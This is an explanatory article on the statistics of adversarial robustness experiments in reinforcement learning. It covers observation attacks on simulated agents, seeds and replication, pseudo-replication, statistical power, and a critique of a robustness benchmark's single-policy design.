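# Statistical reliability of adversarial robustness experiments in reinforcement learning

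## What a robustness experiment on a reinforcement-learning agent measures

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. An agent is adversarially robust if it keeps earning that reward while an attacker tampers with its inputs. To measure robustness, researchers train agents by several methods, attack them, and rank the methods by how much reward the agents still earn. The reliability of such a ranking is partly a statistical question, because chance affects both the training and the attack, and both take too much computation to repeat many times.

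*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. In an observation attack at test time, the agent has finished learning, and the attacker alters only the numbers the agent receives from its sensors.

### A walking robot

Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* describes a standard test case, a two-dimensional, two-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. At every time step, the agent receives 17 numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and the matching velocities) and returns six torques to apply to the robot's joints. The policy is the fixed network that computes the torques from the 17 numbers.

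At each step, the robot receives one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for strong torques. An episode, or one play-through, ends when the torso drops too low, rises too high or tips by more than one radian, or after 1,000 steps (eight seconds of simulated time). The return is the total reward of the episode. A robot that stood still for the full eight seconds would collect about 1,000, so a return of 4,500 means a run at roughly 3.5 metres per second without a fall, and a return of 800 usually means an early fall.

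The simulator adds a little random noise to the starting pose, so the same policy earns a different return in each episode. Training is much more random, because the network starts from random weights and explores with random actions, and small early differences can lead to a different gait. A training run is one complete training from scratch, and it produces one policy.

A seed is a number that fixes a random process, so the same seed reproduces the same draws. Researchers often write only "seeds", which is ambiguous because a training seed, an attacker seed and an evaluation seed fix different things. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) used three training seeds for each method, three attacker seeds for one type of attacker, and 20 evaluation seeds with 50 episodes each. The evaluation software in *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library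 for robustness experiments, computes a separate seed for every episode from an experiment seed and the episode's number, so anyone can replay the same episodes.

### Train, attack, compare

In the first of the experiment's three steps, researchers train policies with each method under comparison. On the walker, Andam and colleagues trained every policy for two million time steps using PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm) and the same small network. The methods differ in what they add to PPO. SA-PPO adds a penalty when a small change in the observation would change the action a lot, and ATLA-PPO alternates between training the agent and training an attacker.

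Next, the researchers freeze each policy and run attacks against it. They then compare the mean returns under attack, along with the "natural" return without an attack.

What the attacker may do needs an exact definition, and most of the field uses the one that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced under the name of state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. Zhang and colleagues add a set B(s) for every state s, containing the false states that the attacker may show in place of s. In their experiments it is a box around the truth:

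B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

The infinity norm (‖·‖∞) of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single number. For the walker, the usual perturbation budget ε is 0.05, so once the 17 readings are rescaled to a common scale, the attacker can change any or all of them by up to 0.05 each.

The attacker is then a function ν that picks a false state ν(s) from B(s). The policy π draws its action a from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment transitions from the true state s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The attack changes the reading of the robot's knee position without moving the knee, so it does harm only by making the agent choose worse actions.

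Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, some attacker achieves the lowest possible value from every state, so worst-case performance is well defined. An experiment tries only some attackers and records the lowest mean return, and the true worst case may be lower. Apart from sampling noise, any error in a measured worst-case return therefore makes the agent look more robust than it is.

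Theory gives an upper limit on the loss an attack can cause, but a weak one. Zhang and colleagues bounded the loss by how much the policy's action probabilities can shift. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) corrected the constant in that bound in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The drop in expected discounted return is at most 2·Rmax/(1 − γ)² times the average shift, where Rmax is the largest reward of a single step and the shift (total variation distance) runs from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the factor is 20,000·Rmax. But the discounted return always lies between −100·Rmax and +100·Rmax, so it cannot drop by more than 200·Rmax. The bound is therefore informative only for an average shift below 0.01, so researchers measure robustness by running attacks and recording the results.

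Observation attacks can also succeed against agents that don't use neural networks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the exact best policy for a small grid of squares without a neural network. An attacker that could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one repeatedly drove the agent following this policy into a trap.

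### Noise, gradients and learned attackers

The simplest attacker adds random noise within the budget. It needs no access to the policy and almost no computation, and it mostly serves as a baseline.

Gradient attackers need access to the network itself, called white-box access. The gradient shows which direction to nudge each input to change the output most. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as taking a single step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and moves the result back inside the box if it leaves. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act from images, compares the two at equal budget, with one FGSM step of size ε and ten PGD steps of size ε/10.

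PGD often starts from a random point in the box, so it has an attacker seed too. A poor starting point can weaken the attack and make a policy look safer than it is. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) therefore includes a check with five random starts per episode, scored by the lowest success rate.

A gradient attacker also needs an objective. An attack on an image classifier can push the output away from the correct label, but a walking robot has no correct label. One option is to make the action differ as much as possible from the one the policy would have taken, which Zhang and colleagues call the maximal action difference attack. Another is to push the policy toward the action with the lowest estimated value.

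Either way, the attacker optimizes each time step separately. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attackers myopic because they only try to spoil the current action, whereas a better attacker would accept a step that looks harmless now to lead the agent into a bad state later. Unlike in supervised learning, the effects of perturbations compound over an episode, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stresses.

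Learned attackers are meant to account for this, and each must be trained against the policy it will attack. Three of them appear throughout the literature.

Robust Sarsa, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, runs the frozen policy and trains a second network to predict the return that follows each action. A penalty keeps these predictions from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. The attacker then takes gradient steps on the observation to push the policy towards the action with the lowest predicted return. The attack needs the policy's gradients but not the value estimates from the policy's own training.

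SA-RL (Zhang et al., 2021) trains a second agent to attack the victim. The attacker's action is the perturbation, clipped to the budget, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. The attacker needs no gradients from the victim, which it can treat as part of the environment.

PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues, divides the attack between a "director" and an "actor". The director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses an action for the victim to take. The actor then uses the victim's gradients to find the permitted observation that comes closest to producing that action. On the walker, the director searches over six numbers, while SA-RL searches over 17. The reduction is far greater in video games, where the director chooses among at most 18 or so actions but the observation is a whole image.

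Sun and colleagues ran these attackers against one undefended PPO walker at ε = 0.05. Its mean return was 4,472 without attack, 3,007 under random noise, 2,869 under the maximal action difference attack, 1,336 under Robust Sarsa, 1,086 under SA-RL and 804 under PA-AD. The same policy kept about two thirds of its return under random noise but less than a fifth under PA-AD.

No attacker is always the strongest, either. On HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, SA-RL reduced the return to −660, while PA-AD reduced it only to −356. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, one agent still scored 20 under SA-RL but −21 under PA-AD, because SA-RL had failed to learn a good attack from images in the training steps it had. A learned attacker has its own learning rate and other settings, and if it fails to learn a good attack, the agent's return stays high, just as it would if the policy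 were robust.

### Mean, spread and precision

Suppose a method produces five policies from five training seeds, and their mean returns under attack are 1,100, 2,600, 2,900, 3,300 and 3,600. These numbers are invented but not unusual. The mean across the five policies is 2,700.

The standard deviation measures how widely the values scatter around their mean. The squared differences between the values and the mean add up to 3,780,000. Dividing this sum by four, one less than the number of values, and taking the square root gives 972. The divisor is four because the calculation uses the sample's own mean, and the fifth value can be worked out from that mean and the other four.

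The standard error measures how precisely the five values estimate the method's true mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values, here 972/√5 = 435. Habibzadeh (2025) remarks in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* that many authors report the standard error because it is always smaller than the standard deviation and makes the data look less variable. Training more policies shrinks the standard error but generally not the standard deviation. Halving the standard error takes four times as many policies.

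A 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. Intervals calculated this way contain the true mean in 95% of experiments, if the values are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. The multiple is 1.960 for very large samples, according to NIST's *Section 9. Reference Tables* (2019), and 2.228 for eleven values. It rises to 2.776 for five values, because so few values give only a rough estimate of the scatter. The interval is therefore 2,700 ± 1,207, or about 1,490 to 3,910. If a rival method had a true mean of 3,500, that mean would fall well within this interval.

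Error bars of one standard error give much less than 95% confidence. With three values, such a bar is only a 58% confidence interval, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*.

### Choices that can change the winner

Experimenters must choose how many policies to train, which attackers to test and how many, how often and how strongly they attack, and how many episodes to average over. Each choice can change which method ranks first.

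The number of policies matters because a single training run may produce an unusually good or bad one. In the invented example, an experimenter who trained only once could have reported 1,100 or 3,600 for the same method. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 policies per method for their main 2020 comparison of PPO with SA-PPO. In 2021 they trained 21 per set-up and reported the median one. Andam and colleagues trained three. Worst-case scores may vary especially widely between policies. In the path-finding study, three training seeds gave mean success rates under attack of 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but success rates in the worst attack condition of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%.

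The choice of attackers can reverse the ranking of two methods. The table shows mean returns on the walker at ε = 0.05 for two pairs of methods. PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the training attacker. Advis, Andam and colleagues' own method, estimates the worst-case return from episodes already collected in ordinary training.

| Source | Method | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
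| Sun and colleagues | SA-PPO | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 | 1,042 |
| Sun and colleagues | ATLA-PPO | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 1,224 |
| Andam and colleagues | PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Andam and colleagues | Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |

SA-PPO beats ATLA-PPO under the Robust Sarsa attack but loses to it under SA-RL and PA-AD. PA-ATLA beats Advis under SA-RL and PA-AD and has the better average across the three attacks, but Advis has the better worst case. Without Robust Sarsa, PA-ATLA would beat Advis under every attack, on average and in the worst case.

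The number of attackers also matters, because adding one can lower the worst case but never raise it, and may lower it for one method but not another. Andam and colleagues tried 2,328 attackers per agent and put the number in earlier work at 30 to 216. Sun and colleagues had measured 3,966 for PA-ATLA under Robust Sarsa, compared with 1,624 in the table. But Andam and colleagues also trained the method without the extra penalty common in earlier work, and used a newer version of the simulated robot, so it is unclear from the two figures alone how much of the difference comes from the larger search.

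Attack frequency is the share of time steps at which the attacker acts. The definition above allows an attack at every step, but some attackers act only occasionally. A gait that recovers well from single stumbles could rank above another gait under occasional attacks and below it under constant ones.

The ranking of methods can reverse as attack strength changes. Of the six methods Andam and colleagues tested on the walker, WocaR-RL, which trains an additional network to estimate worst-case values, had the highest return without an attack (6,403) and the lowest in the worst case at ε = 0.05 (185). Advis ranked fifth without an attack and first in the worst case. Their curves must cross somewhere between ε = 0 and ε = 0.05, and an experiment at a single strength cannot show where. The sample command in *RoAd-RL* runs four strengths, from 0 to 0.05.

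An experiment measures each policy more precisely when it runs more episodes. Under PA-AD, ATLA-PPO leads SA-PPO in the table by 182 points. Sun and colleagues averaged over 50 episodes, with standard deviations of 770 and 153, so the standard error of the difference is about 111. The lead is 1.6 standard errors, too little to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. Over 1,000 episodes with the same scatter, the same lead would be more than seven standard errors, enough to establish which of these two policies withstands this attacker better. A new training run of either method could still reverse the order.

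## What counts as an independent run

A comparison of SA-PPO with ATLA-PPO can show whether one SA-PPO policy withstands attacks better than one ATLA-PPO policy, or whether the SA-PPO training method tends to produce policies that withstand attacks better. Comparing two policies requires many episodes, since each episode is a new sample of how they behave. If the researcher wants to compare the methods, each training run is one sample of what a method produces, so they need to train many policies with each.

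*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a single agent to a laboratory rat, and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies. Timing one rat in a maze a thousand times measures that rat precisely but reveals very little about the subspecies. Even in a small maze, the best and worst of 30 agents that learned with the same simple algorithm performed very differently.

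In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure the reliability of algorithms and finished policies separately. For an algorithm, they compute the spread across training runs and the mean of the worst runs. For a finished policy, they compute the same two quantities across its episodes. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

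### How much policies from one method differ

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured variation within and between policies in Atari video games, without any attacker. They trained ten policies, each from a different training seed, for each of three algorithms on each of five games (150 policies in all), and recorded each policy's scores over 100 plays.

The pattern of scores depended on the game and the algorithm. In one set of ten policies, all had much the same distribution of scores, so a researcher who ran only a few games with each could have mistaken random variation between episodes for differences between policies. In Space Invaders, the scores formed two peaks only when Clary and colleagues pooled all ten policies, so the policies differed from one another. In Q\*bert, the scores of each policy trained with one of the algorithms formed two peaks, and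 the policies' mean score of 2,425 was among the scores they reached least often.

These results are old and concern ordinary performance. Robustness could vary more or less than performance does. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), an early study of such attacks, Huang, Papernot and colleagues noted that a network's random starting weights affect which states it meets in training, so two policies for the same task could differ significantly. They suggested that some algorithms might produce policies more resistant to attack than others, but the same reasoning applies to two training runs of one algorithm.

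In one experiment, researchers computed perturbations on one policy and applied them to a second policy that the same algorithm had trained from different starting weights. The perturbations still harmed the second policy, but less than perturbations computed on it directly, so the two policies had partly different weaknesses.

Huang and colleagues' experiment was too small to measure how much vulnerability varies between policies. They trained five policies per game and algorithm, kept at most three of those that scored within 80% of the best, and averaged ten episodes for each result. For some combinations of game and algorithm, only one policy qualified. They found that policies trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for every action, were more vulnerable than those trained with two other algorithms. That finding is based on a handful of policies per game, all from successful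 training runs.

Across the three policies in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points for the mean success rate under attack and 6.0 points for the worst attack condition. Some of that difference may be episode noise, because a single condition has fewer episodes than all the conditions combined. Still, a researcher who saw only the mean success rates would conclude that one training run was enough.

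### The variance of a method's mean

Suppose a researcher trains P policies with one method, trains A attackers against each policy, and runs E episodes with each attacker. Every return is then the sum of four parts:

- the method's true mean
- the amount by which this policy beats or trails the method's average policy
- the amount by which this attacker does less or more damage to this policy than the average attacker does
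- the luck of the episode

Each of the last three parts has its own variance, or squared standard deviation. If the parts are independent, the variance of the overall mean is

between-policy variance / P + between-attacker variance / (P × A) + episode variance / (P × A × E)

and the standard error is its square root. Each part averages out only over the number of times the researcher drew it afresh. All the episodes of a fragile policy share its fragility, so running more of them does not average the fragility away.

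Statisticians call this design nested, because each learned attacker belongs to the one policy it trained against.

Take one attacker per policy, a standard deviation of 1,000 between policies (close to the 972 of the five invented policies) and one of 500 between episodes. With a single attacker per policy, nobody can distinguish a fragile policy from a strong attacker, so the 1,000 covers both. Here are two ways to spend 600 episodes:

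| Design | Variance from policies | Variance from episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 policy, 600 episodes | 1,000,000 | 417 | about 1,000 |
| 10 policies, 60 episodes each | 100,000 | 417 | about 317 |

With a single policy, the standard error would still be 1,000 after a million episodes. The ten-policy design is about as precise as 12 episodes each played by a newly trained policy, while the single-policy design is equivalent to little more than one such episode.

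Extra attackers don't reduce the standard error much either. Suppose the standard deviation between attackers is 600, and the researcher trains three policies and 20 attackers per policy, then runs 50 episodes per attacker. The standard error is 583. Doubling both the attackers and the episodes per attacker quadruples the number of episodes but lowers the standard error only to 580. Doubling the number of policies instead lowers it to 412, although a training run takes far more compute than an episode.

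The formula assumes that the policies are an unselected sample of what the method produces. If a researcher trains five and keeps the best three, as Huang and colleagues sometimes did, the mean reflects both the method and the selection. The formula also assumes that the attackers are random draws, such as those produced by training one attack repeatedly with different attacker seeds. Andam and colleagues ran 1,296 PA-AD attackers per agent, using three seeds for each of 432 settings. Only the seeds are random draws, since the settings come from a fixed grid.

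The formula also applies only to averages. A worst-case return is a minimum over attackers, so changing the number of attackers changes the quantity being measured. The researcher can still find each policy's worst-case return under a fixed search, then calculate the mean and standard error across the P policies as usual.

### Pseudo-replication

Pseudo-replication means treating repeated measurements of one policy as if they came from independent policies. The term comes from Hurlbert. His definition, quoted in *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, covers statistical tests on experiments with many samples but no repeats of the treatment, and on experiments whose repeats were not independent.

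Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the example of a biologist who suspects that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. The biologist could weigh the brains of one male and one female five times each, or weigh the brains of five males and five females once each. Both plans yield ten measurements, but the first compares only two animals. Lazic and colleagues checked 200 published animal studies and found that 46% had counted repeated measurements as independent samples, 22% had replicated the correct unit, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

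*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in a single run and reports a sample size of a million, when the sample size is one.

Treating episodes as independent runs can greatly understate the standard error. In the ten-policy design above, a researcher who pooled all 600 episodes and divided their standard deviation by √600 would report a standard error of about 45. The correct figure is 317, seven times as large. In the single-policy design, the same calculation gives 20, while the true standard error for the method is 1,000.

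An error of this kind can also create a significant result. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) demonstrates this deliberately with a comparison of two ways to train classifiers. Its 90 pairs of results include two readings of each trained run, and treating all 90 as independent overstates the effective sample size roughly tenfold. The same average difference was significant at the usual threshold with the inflated count but not with the correct one.

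Krishnamachari recommends summarising each independent run by one number and calculating the statistics from those numbers. The ten-policy design then has ten means and a sample size of ten. This remedy does not work for the single-policy design, because one policy contains no information about how much policies differ. Lazic and colleagues point out that no analysis after the experiment can make up for the missing replicates.

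What counts as a replicate depends on what the researcher can assign to a treatment. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. A training method acts on a whole training run, so the unit is the policy. An input filter cleans up observations before a finished policy receives them, and the researcher can switch it on for some episodes and off for others. Running many episodes on one policy therefore measures what the filter does for that policy, but not whether it would help other policies. Generalizing to other policies would be the mistake Jordan (2018) warns against in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, which is applying a conclusion to the wrong population.

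### The RoAd-RL benchmark

The benchmark in *RoAd-RL* is a good test case because it has so many episodes, 115,200 in total. It covers 192 configurations, which combine six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight filter conditions (including no filter). The agents come from three training algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on two tasks, landing a spacecraft in LunarLander and driving in Highway. Each configuration has three seeds and runs 40 episodes per seed at each of five perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, for a total of 600 episodes.

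The three seeds are evaluation seeds. In the example command on the *RoAd-RL* library's web page, one saved policy plays 40 episodes with each of the seeds 0, 1 and 2. The paper's formula for computing seeds covers only evaluation episodes, and its table of trained agents has one training record per algorithm and task. So the benchmark apparently uses six policies, one for each algorithm on each task (P = 1). The seed formula also suggests that every configuration replays the same 120 starting positions. This makes a comparison of two filters on one policy more precise, since both get the same easy and hard starts, but it doesn't increase the number of policies.

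Four experiments, side by side, show how little an episode count reveals about replication:

| Study | Policies per method and task | Attacks per policy | Episodes per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1 to 3 | 3 versions of FGSM, several strengths | 10 |
| Clary and colleagues | 10 | none | 100 |
| Andam and colleagues | 3 | 2,328 | 1,000 |
| *RoAd-RL* | apparently 1 | 3 attacks, 4 strengths above zero | 120 at each strength |

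Andam and colleagues ran over two million attacked episodes per agent, but Clary and colleagues' ten policies are the better sample for a claim about a training algorithm.

Some of the benchmark's claims pass this check. The paper reports that some filters do more harm than the attacks they should stop. Since the claim is only that such failures happen, a single policy is enough to establish it. The score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the same policy with neither attack nor filter, so 1.0 means no loss. On LunarLander, the DQN policy scored 0.793 under FGSM without a filter and −0.453 with one that clips outlying readings. On Highway, the SAC policy scored 1.002 under FGSM without a filter and 0.153 with a detector that replaces suspicious observations. The table has no error bars, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be episode noise over 600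 episodes.

Smoothing, which averages the last three observations, raised the LunarLander SAC policy's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, so the benefit holds up for that particular policy. The smaller gain for DQN under FGSM, from 0.793 to 0.805, can't be judged without the spread between episodes. The abstract describes smoothing as consistently strong, but the paper's own table shows that on Highway it cut the SAC policy's score under FGSM from 1.002 to 0.541.

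Single training runs cannot support the paper's claims about algorithms. The paper calls SAC particularly vulnerable to PGD on LunarLander and links this to the smooth gradients of such policies. The explanation may be right, but the evidence is one SAC policy, and a policy from a second training run might have scored 0.9. The benchmark also cannot show that robustness depends on the learning algorithm, because it cannot separate each algorithm's effect from the luck of a single run. The contrast between the tasks has slightly more support. Without filters, all three Highway policies scored between 0.969 and 1.004 under attack, while the DQN and SAC policies on LunarLander scored between 0.590 and 0.967.

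The third LunarLander policy, trained with PPO, scored higher under attack than without one: 1.282 under FGSM, 1.428 under PGD and 1.471 under JSMA, an attack that changes only the most influential readings. The paper warns against reading this as robustness, because the policy was weak to begin with and small perturbations sometimes acted as helpful noise. The policy's best average training reward was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC.

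A ratio also exaggerates small changes in a weak policy's reward. If a policy earns 20 without an attack and 29 with one, its score is 1.45, though nine points mean little in a game where good policies earn more than 250. With the outlier filter, the PPO policy scored about −16.6, compared with about −0.5 for DQN, which also suggests a very small denominator. Several more PPO runs would have shown whether this one was typical.

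PPO's results on Highway are odd in another way, because the score is 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and filter, including the filters that ruined the SAC policy. One possible explanation is that the PPO policy takes the same action whatever it observes. No observation attack could affect such a policy, so its score would not measure how well PPO resists these attacks.

### When one policy is the right sample

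Testing a single policy makes sense when that policy is the one to be deployed. If an engineer has already chosen the network that will control a robot, it doesn't matter how other training runs of the same method would have turned out. The between-policy term drops out of the formula, leaving between-attacker variance / A + episode variance / (A × E). If the attacker is also fixed, the standard error of 20 from the 600 episodes in the earlier example is correct.

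Lazic and colleagues describe medical experiments on a single subject, in which the researcher randomly assigns periods of time to treatment or no treatment. An engineer can similarly compare two filters on the deployed policy by randomly assigning each episode to one of them.

Clary and colleagues warn that an engineer who picks the best of several policies by mean score will favour those that were lucky in the test, so the winning score is probably too high. This bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of test episodes. To get a fair estimate, the engineer needs to test the chosen policy on new evaluation seeds, and against new attackers if attacks were used to choose it. A policy retrained later, even with the same method and settings, is a new policy and needs its own test.

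## How many trained policies a comparison needs

The number of policies needed to compare two training methods depends on the true gap between the methods and on how much policies trained with the same method vary.

### Power and effect size

A significance test starts from the assumption that two methods are equally good on average. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. When two methods are equal, one comparison out of 20 will still show a significant difference, and this result is called a false positive. A test is two-sided if a lead by either method counts, and one-sided if the researcher decided in advance to look for a lead by one particular method.

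An experiment can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the chance of detecting one, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Power depends on the effect size. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on power for reinforcement learning, defines effect size as the difference between the two methods' mean returns. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation between policies gives d, so one rule can apply to every task. For example, if policies from one method have a standard deviation of 1,000, a true difference of 500 points gives d = 0.5.

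Suppose a researcher trains n policies with each method, and the standard deviation between policies is σ for both. Each method's mean then has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between the two means has twice that variance, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

In a large sample, a two-sided test calls the difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference scatters around the true one, so if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments would fall short. For 80% of them to succeed, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true gap must therefore be

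(1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Dividing by σ turns the gap into d, and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Halving the gap quadruples the number of policies needed. The exact numbers are slightly higher, because the t-test, the standard test for comparing two means, uses a larger multiplier than 1.96 in small samples. The test needs 6 policies per method for d = 2, 17 for d = 1 and 64 for d = 0.5.

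If walkers' scores vary as much as those of the five invented policies, with a standard deviation of 972, ATLA-PPO's 182-point lead over SA-PPO under the PA-AD attack is only 0.19 standard deviations. By the rule, detecting a lead that small would take about 450 policies per method. In the worst case, Advis's 531-point lead over PA-ATLA is 0.55 standard deviations and would take more than 50 policies per method to detect, whereas Andam and colleagues trained three.

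The table shows the power of a two-sided t-test for different numbers of policies, along with the 95% confidence interval for one method's mean.

| Policies per method | 95% interval | Power at d = 2 | Power at d = 1 | Power at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | mean ± 2.48 SD | 46% | 16% | 8% |
| 5 | mean ± 1.24 SD | 79% | 29% | 11% |
| 10 | mean ± 0.72 SD | 99% | 56% | 19% |
| 20 | mean ± 0.47 SD | over 99% | 87% | 34% |

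With three policies per method, an experiment misses a gap of one standard deviation about five times out of six, so a result of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that two methods are equally robust.

Low power also distorts the positive results. With three policies per method, the observed gap must exceed 2.27 times the observed standard deviation to be significant. If the true gap is one standard deviation, every significant result overstates the gap, understates the standard deviation, or does both. Someone who reads only the significant results will think that defences differ more than they do.

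### The limits of three policies

With three trained policies, the multiplier is 4.303, as Patterson and colleagues note, and dividing it by √3 gives an interval of 2.48 standard deviations on either side of the mean. For walkers with a standard deviation of 1,000, the interval covers nearly 5,000 points, more than the undefended PPO walker earned without any attack. Training five policies instead of three halves the interval, mainly because the multiplier drops to 2.776.

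The standard deviation in that formula is also estimated from only three results. If results follow a bell curve, there is a 22% chance that the standard deviation estimated from three policies is less than half the true value. With ten policies, the chance is about 1%. A researcher whose three policies happen to have similar results will report an interval that is too narrow and will be unable to tell this from the data.

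A permutation test does not assume a normal distribution. If the training method makes no difference, the labels "method A" and "method B" on six policies are arbitrary, and any three of the six were equally likely to be labelled A. There are 20 ways to choose those three. The researcher calculates the difference in means for each, and the p-value is the share of the 20 that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

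The clearest possible result is that all three policies from one method beat all three from the other. Swapping the two labels gives an equally large difference in the other direction, so two of the 20 labellings are this extreme and the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. It cannot be lower, however far apart the scores are, so no comparison between two of Andam and colleagues' methods on a single task could reach the 5% level in this test. With four policies per method, there are 70 labellings and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. With five, there are 252 labellings and the smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

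A t-test on the same six numbers can give a much smaller p-value because it assumes the values are normally distributed, but three values per method are too few to check that assumption.

Patterson and colleagues recommend a paired comparison, in which the researcher runs both methods with the same seeds and analyses the difference for each seed. This cancels out luck that affects both methods, such as a difficult starting position. But it only helps if the shared seed makes both policies better or worse together, and that can fail for simple reasons. For example, Patterson and colleagues describe two neural networks of different sizes that start from the same seed. The larger network uses more random numbers for its starting weights, so the two agents begin the task in different places. Giving the agent and the environment separate seeds avoids this.

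Pairing also raises the minimum number of runs for a permutation test, because labels can be swapped only within each pair. Three pairs allow eight labellings, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. It takes at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

### When results do not follow a bell curve

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten policies on HalfCheetah with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the training seed between runs. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave p = 0.0016.

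Henderson and colleagues report results for only one of the 126 ways to divide their ten runs into two groups of five. Their experiment therefore shows that a false difference this large can occur, but not how often.

Colas and colleagues did measure how often false differences occur, also on HalfCheetah. They took 42 training runs of one version of DDPG, another algorithm for continuous control, and repeatedly drew two random groups from them, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive. They tested for differences with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and with the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed results, with repeats, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting differences as the confidence interval.

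With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. A resampled group can never contain a run worse than the worst one observed, so small samples make the interval too narrow. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap for fewer than 20 runs. Welch's test gave false positives somewhat more than 5% of the time, and they suspect the excess arose because the returns seemed to form two peaks.

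One comparison between two groups of five runs produced a false positive, since both groups used exactly the same DDPG code. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564.

A power calculation requires the standard deviation before the experiment has measured it, so researchers usually run a small pilot to estimate it. Colas and colleagues trained five policies with each of two DDPG variants and got means of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that five runs per variant would miss a gap of this size 51% of the time, and ten runs would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs per variant, the means were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037. Their calculation assumed a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have required 13 runs.

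The plan worked there, but a pilot of five runs can badly underestimate the standard deviation. The estimate is about 6% too low on average, and Colas and colleagues show that an underestimate of 40% is not unusual. The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the percentage error in the number of runs is even larger. In their example, with a true effect of 0.9, the researcher would choose 7 runs per method instead of the 17 needed, and the real power would be slightly under 50%.

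They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs per method. For an effect of one standard deviation, that pilot would need more runs than the main experiment. Their other suggestion, to train more policies than the calculation prescribes, takes less compute.

A bell curve describes results particularly poorly when training sometimes fails outright. Patterson and colleagues studied DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, where about 5% of runs performed far worse than the rest. One sample of ten runs included none of these failures, so its mean was too high and its spread too small, and four kinds of confidence interval missed the true mean, estimated from 250 runs. An interval that made fewer assumptions did contain the true mean, but it was so wide that showing a difference from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

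If 5% of runs fail, a sample of ten runs has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including no failures, and a sample of three has an 86% chance. Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example, and 30 for a good estimate of the mean. But a sample of 20 runs would still include no failures 36% of the time, so their figure of 20 looks optimistic. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure, a researcher needs 59 runs.

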